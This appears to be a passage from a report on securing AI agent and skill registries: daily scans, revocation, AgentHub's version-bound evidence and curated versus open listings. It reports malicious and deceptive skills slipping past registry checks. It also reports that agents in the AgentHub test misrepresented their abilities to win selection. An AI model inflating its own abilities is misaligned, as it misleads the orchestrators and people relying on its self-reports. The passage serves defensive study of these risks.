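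A skill's author can close the second gap by including the set-up instructions in the package, where a scanner can read them and version pinning can keep them unchanged. A remote agent has no equivalent, so a registry has to keep testing its behaviour. Pinning also delays security fixes, because an orchestrator stays on the old version until someone reviews the update.

ClawHub scans skills daily, so a detectable change can go unnoticed for only about a day. The scans also catch skills that were malicious from the start, once antivirus companies learn to recognise the malware. Repeated scans don't help against attacks the scanner can't detect.

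A registry needs a way to withdraw a listing when a check or a user finds a problem. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub can hide, quarantine or revoke listings, and staff can lift a hold if the alarm was false. ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse, and can act against an account automatically if the signs persist after a warning. OpenClaw says that a sign alone doesn't prove abuse.

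Removing a listing from one registry doesn't necessarily remove it from others. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry marks a removed server as "deleted" but usually keeps its details available to the registries that copy its data, which are responsible for dropping the server themselves. An installed skill may also keep running after its listing is removed. Revocation can work faster for remote agents, because an orchestrator that checks an agent's status before each task will stop using a revoked agent immediately.

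### AgentHub: evidence tied to a version

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry that would record test results and withdrawals alongside each listing. Each version of an agent would have a manifest, a structured file that states its abilities, permissions and addresses. The registry would store each manifest under a fingerprint of its contents, so anyone could detect a change.

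An evidence record then supports a particular claim about that version, and doesn't carry over to a new one. It contains the test method, inputs, settings and results, and may include a statement from an outside party. Other people can rerun the test instead of trusting whoever ran it first.

A separate log records when each version becomes active, deprecated, retired or revoked, and why. Nobody can edit past entries, and AgentHub never gives an orchestrator a retired or revoked version. Pautsch and colleagues want withdrawals to be orderly as well as fast, because removing a listing can also do harm. They cite left-pad, a trivial package whose removal from npm disrupted thousands of projects.

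This evidence, like the attestations Mittal proposes, goes out of date if a provider changes the model behind an agent, and the manifest's fingerprint won't show the change.

So far, Pautsch and colleagues have tested only the search. They ran eight A2A agents in four pairs with overlapping abilities, and wrote 24 requests that each had one best answer.

| Search method | Best agent ranked first | Best agent in the top three | Time per request |
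|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 75.0% | 91.7% | 0.01 s |
| Embeddings | 66.7% | 100% | 0.85 s |
| Keywords and embeddings | 83.3% | 95.8% | 0.57 s |
| Both, then interviews with the agents | 73.6% | 98.6% | 101.3 s |

In the last method, the system asked the leading candidates what they could do. This took nearly 180 times as long as the combined search and put the right agent first less often. The difference in accuracy is only about two requests out of 24, so it may be chance, but the interviews clearly brought no large gain. Pautsch and colleagues report that agents misrepresented their abilities to win selection, even though the test had no planted attacker. An interview is another form of self-description, so a registry needs to give agents tasks to get evidence of what they can do. The team planned to test inflated claims, malicious updates and revocation in 2026.

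### Curated and open registries

A curated registry accepts only listings that its operator has approved. Its main advantage is that it has few enough applicants for people to review them properly. If 500 agents apply and a judge wrongly flags 5% of them, reviewers have about 25 false alarms to clear, compared with 4,995 for 99,900 agents. The operator also knows the company behind each agent and has a contract with it, so a dishonest provider can't easily return under a new name. Flooding the shortlist with invented listings would be very hard, because each one would need approval.

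These advantages depend on how carefully the operator reviews listings. The collection that accepted AIR's deceptive skill had only 156 entries, all chosen by a person or team, yet it gave the skill a reputation it hadn't earned. Curation can make such a mistake worse, because users trust approved listings.

Curation also gives one company power over who can compete. Google Cloud Marketplace requires providers to host their products mainly on Google Cloud and to have customer support and a defined sales process. These requirements are reasonable for business software, but they would exclude a student with a good restaurant guide. An operator that sells its own agents would have a further reason to exclude competitors.

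An open registry lets that student publish today, and it can list agents for needs too small to interest a large company. Openness also helps security researchers such as Koi, Zenity, and Liu and colleagues, who could find malicious skills because anyone can download and study what ClawHub and skills.sh publish. Outsiders can't examine a closed catalogue this way, so a lack of reported attacks there is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

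The MCP Registry keeps one open list with few rules, and other registries select from it under stricter policies. A company could then let its orchestrator use the open list to look up opening hours but require a curated list for booking flights. Pautsch and colleagues suggest a similar split within a single registry, with extra vetting for agents that could do the most harm.

The MCP Registry leaves stricter vetting to others. It relies on package registries such as npm to check the code and on the registries that copy its list to check the listings. This works only if they do those checks, and an orchestrator that connects directly to the open list skips the check on listings.
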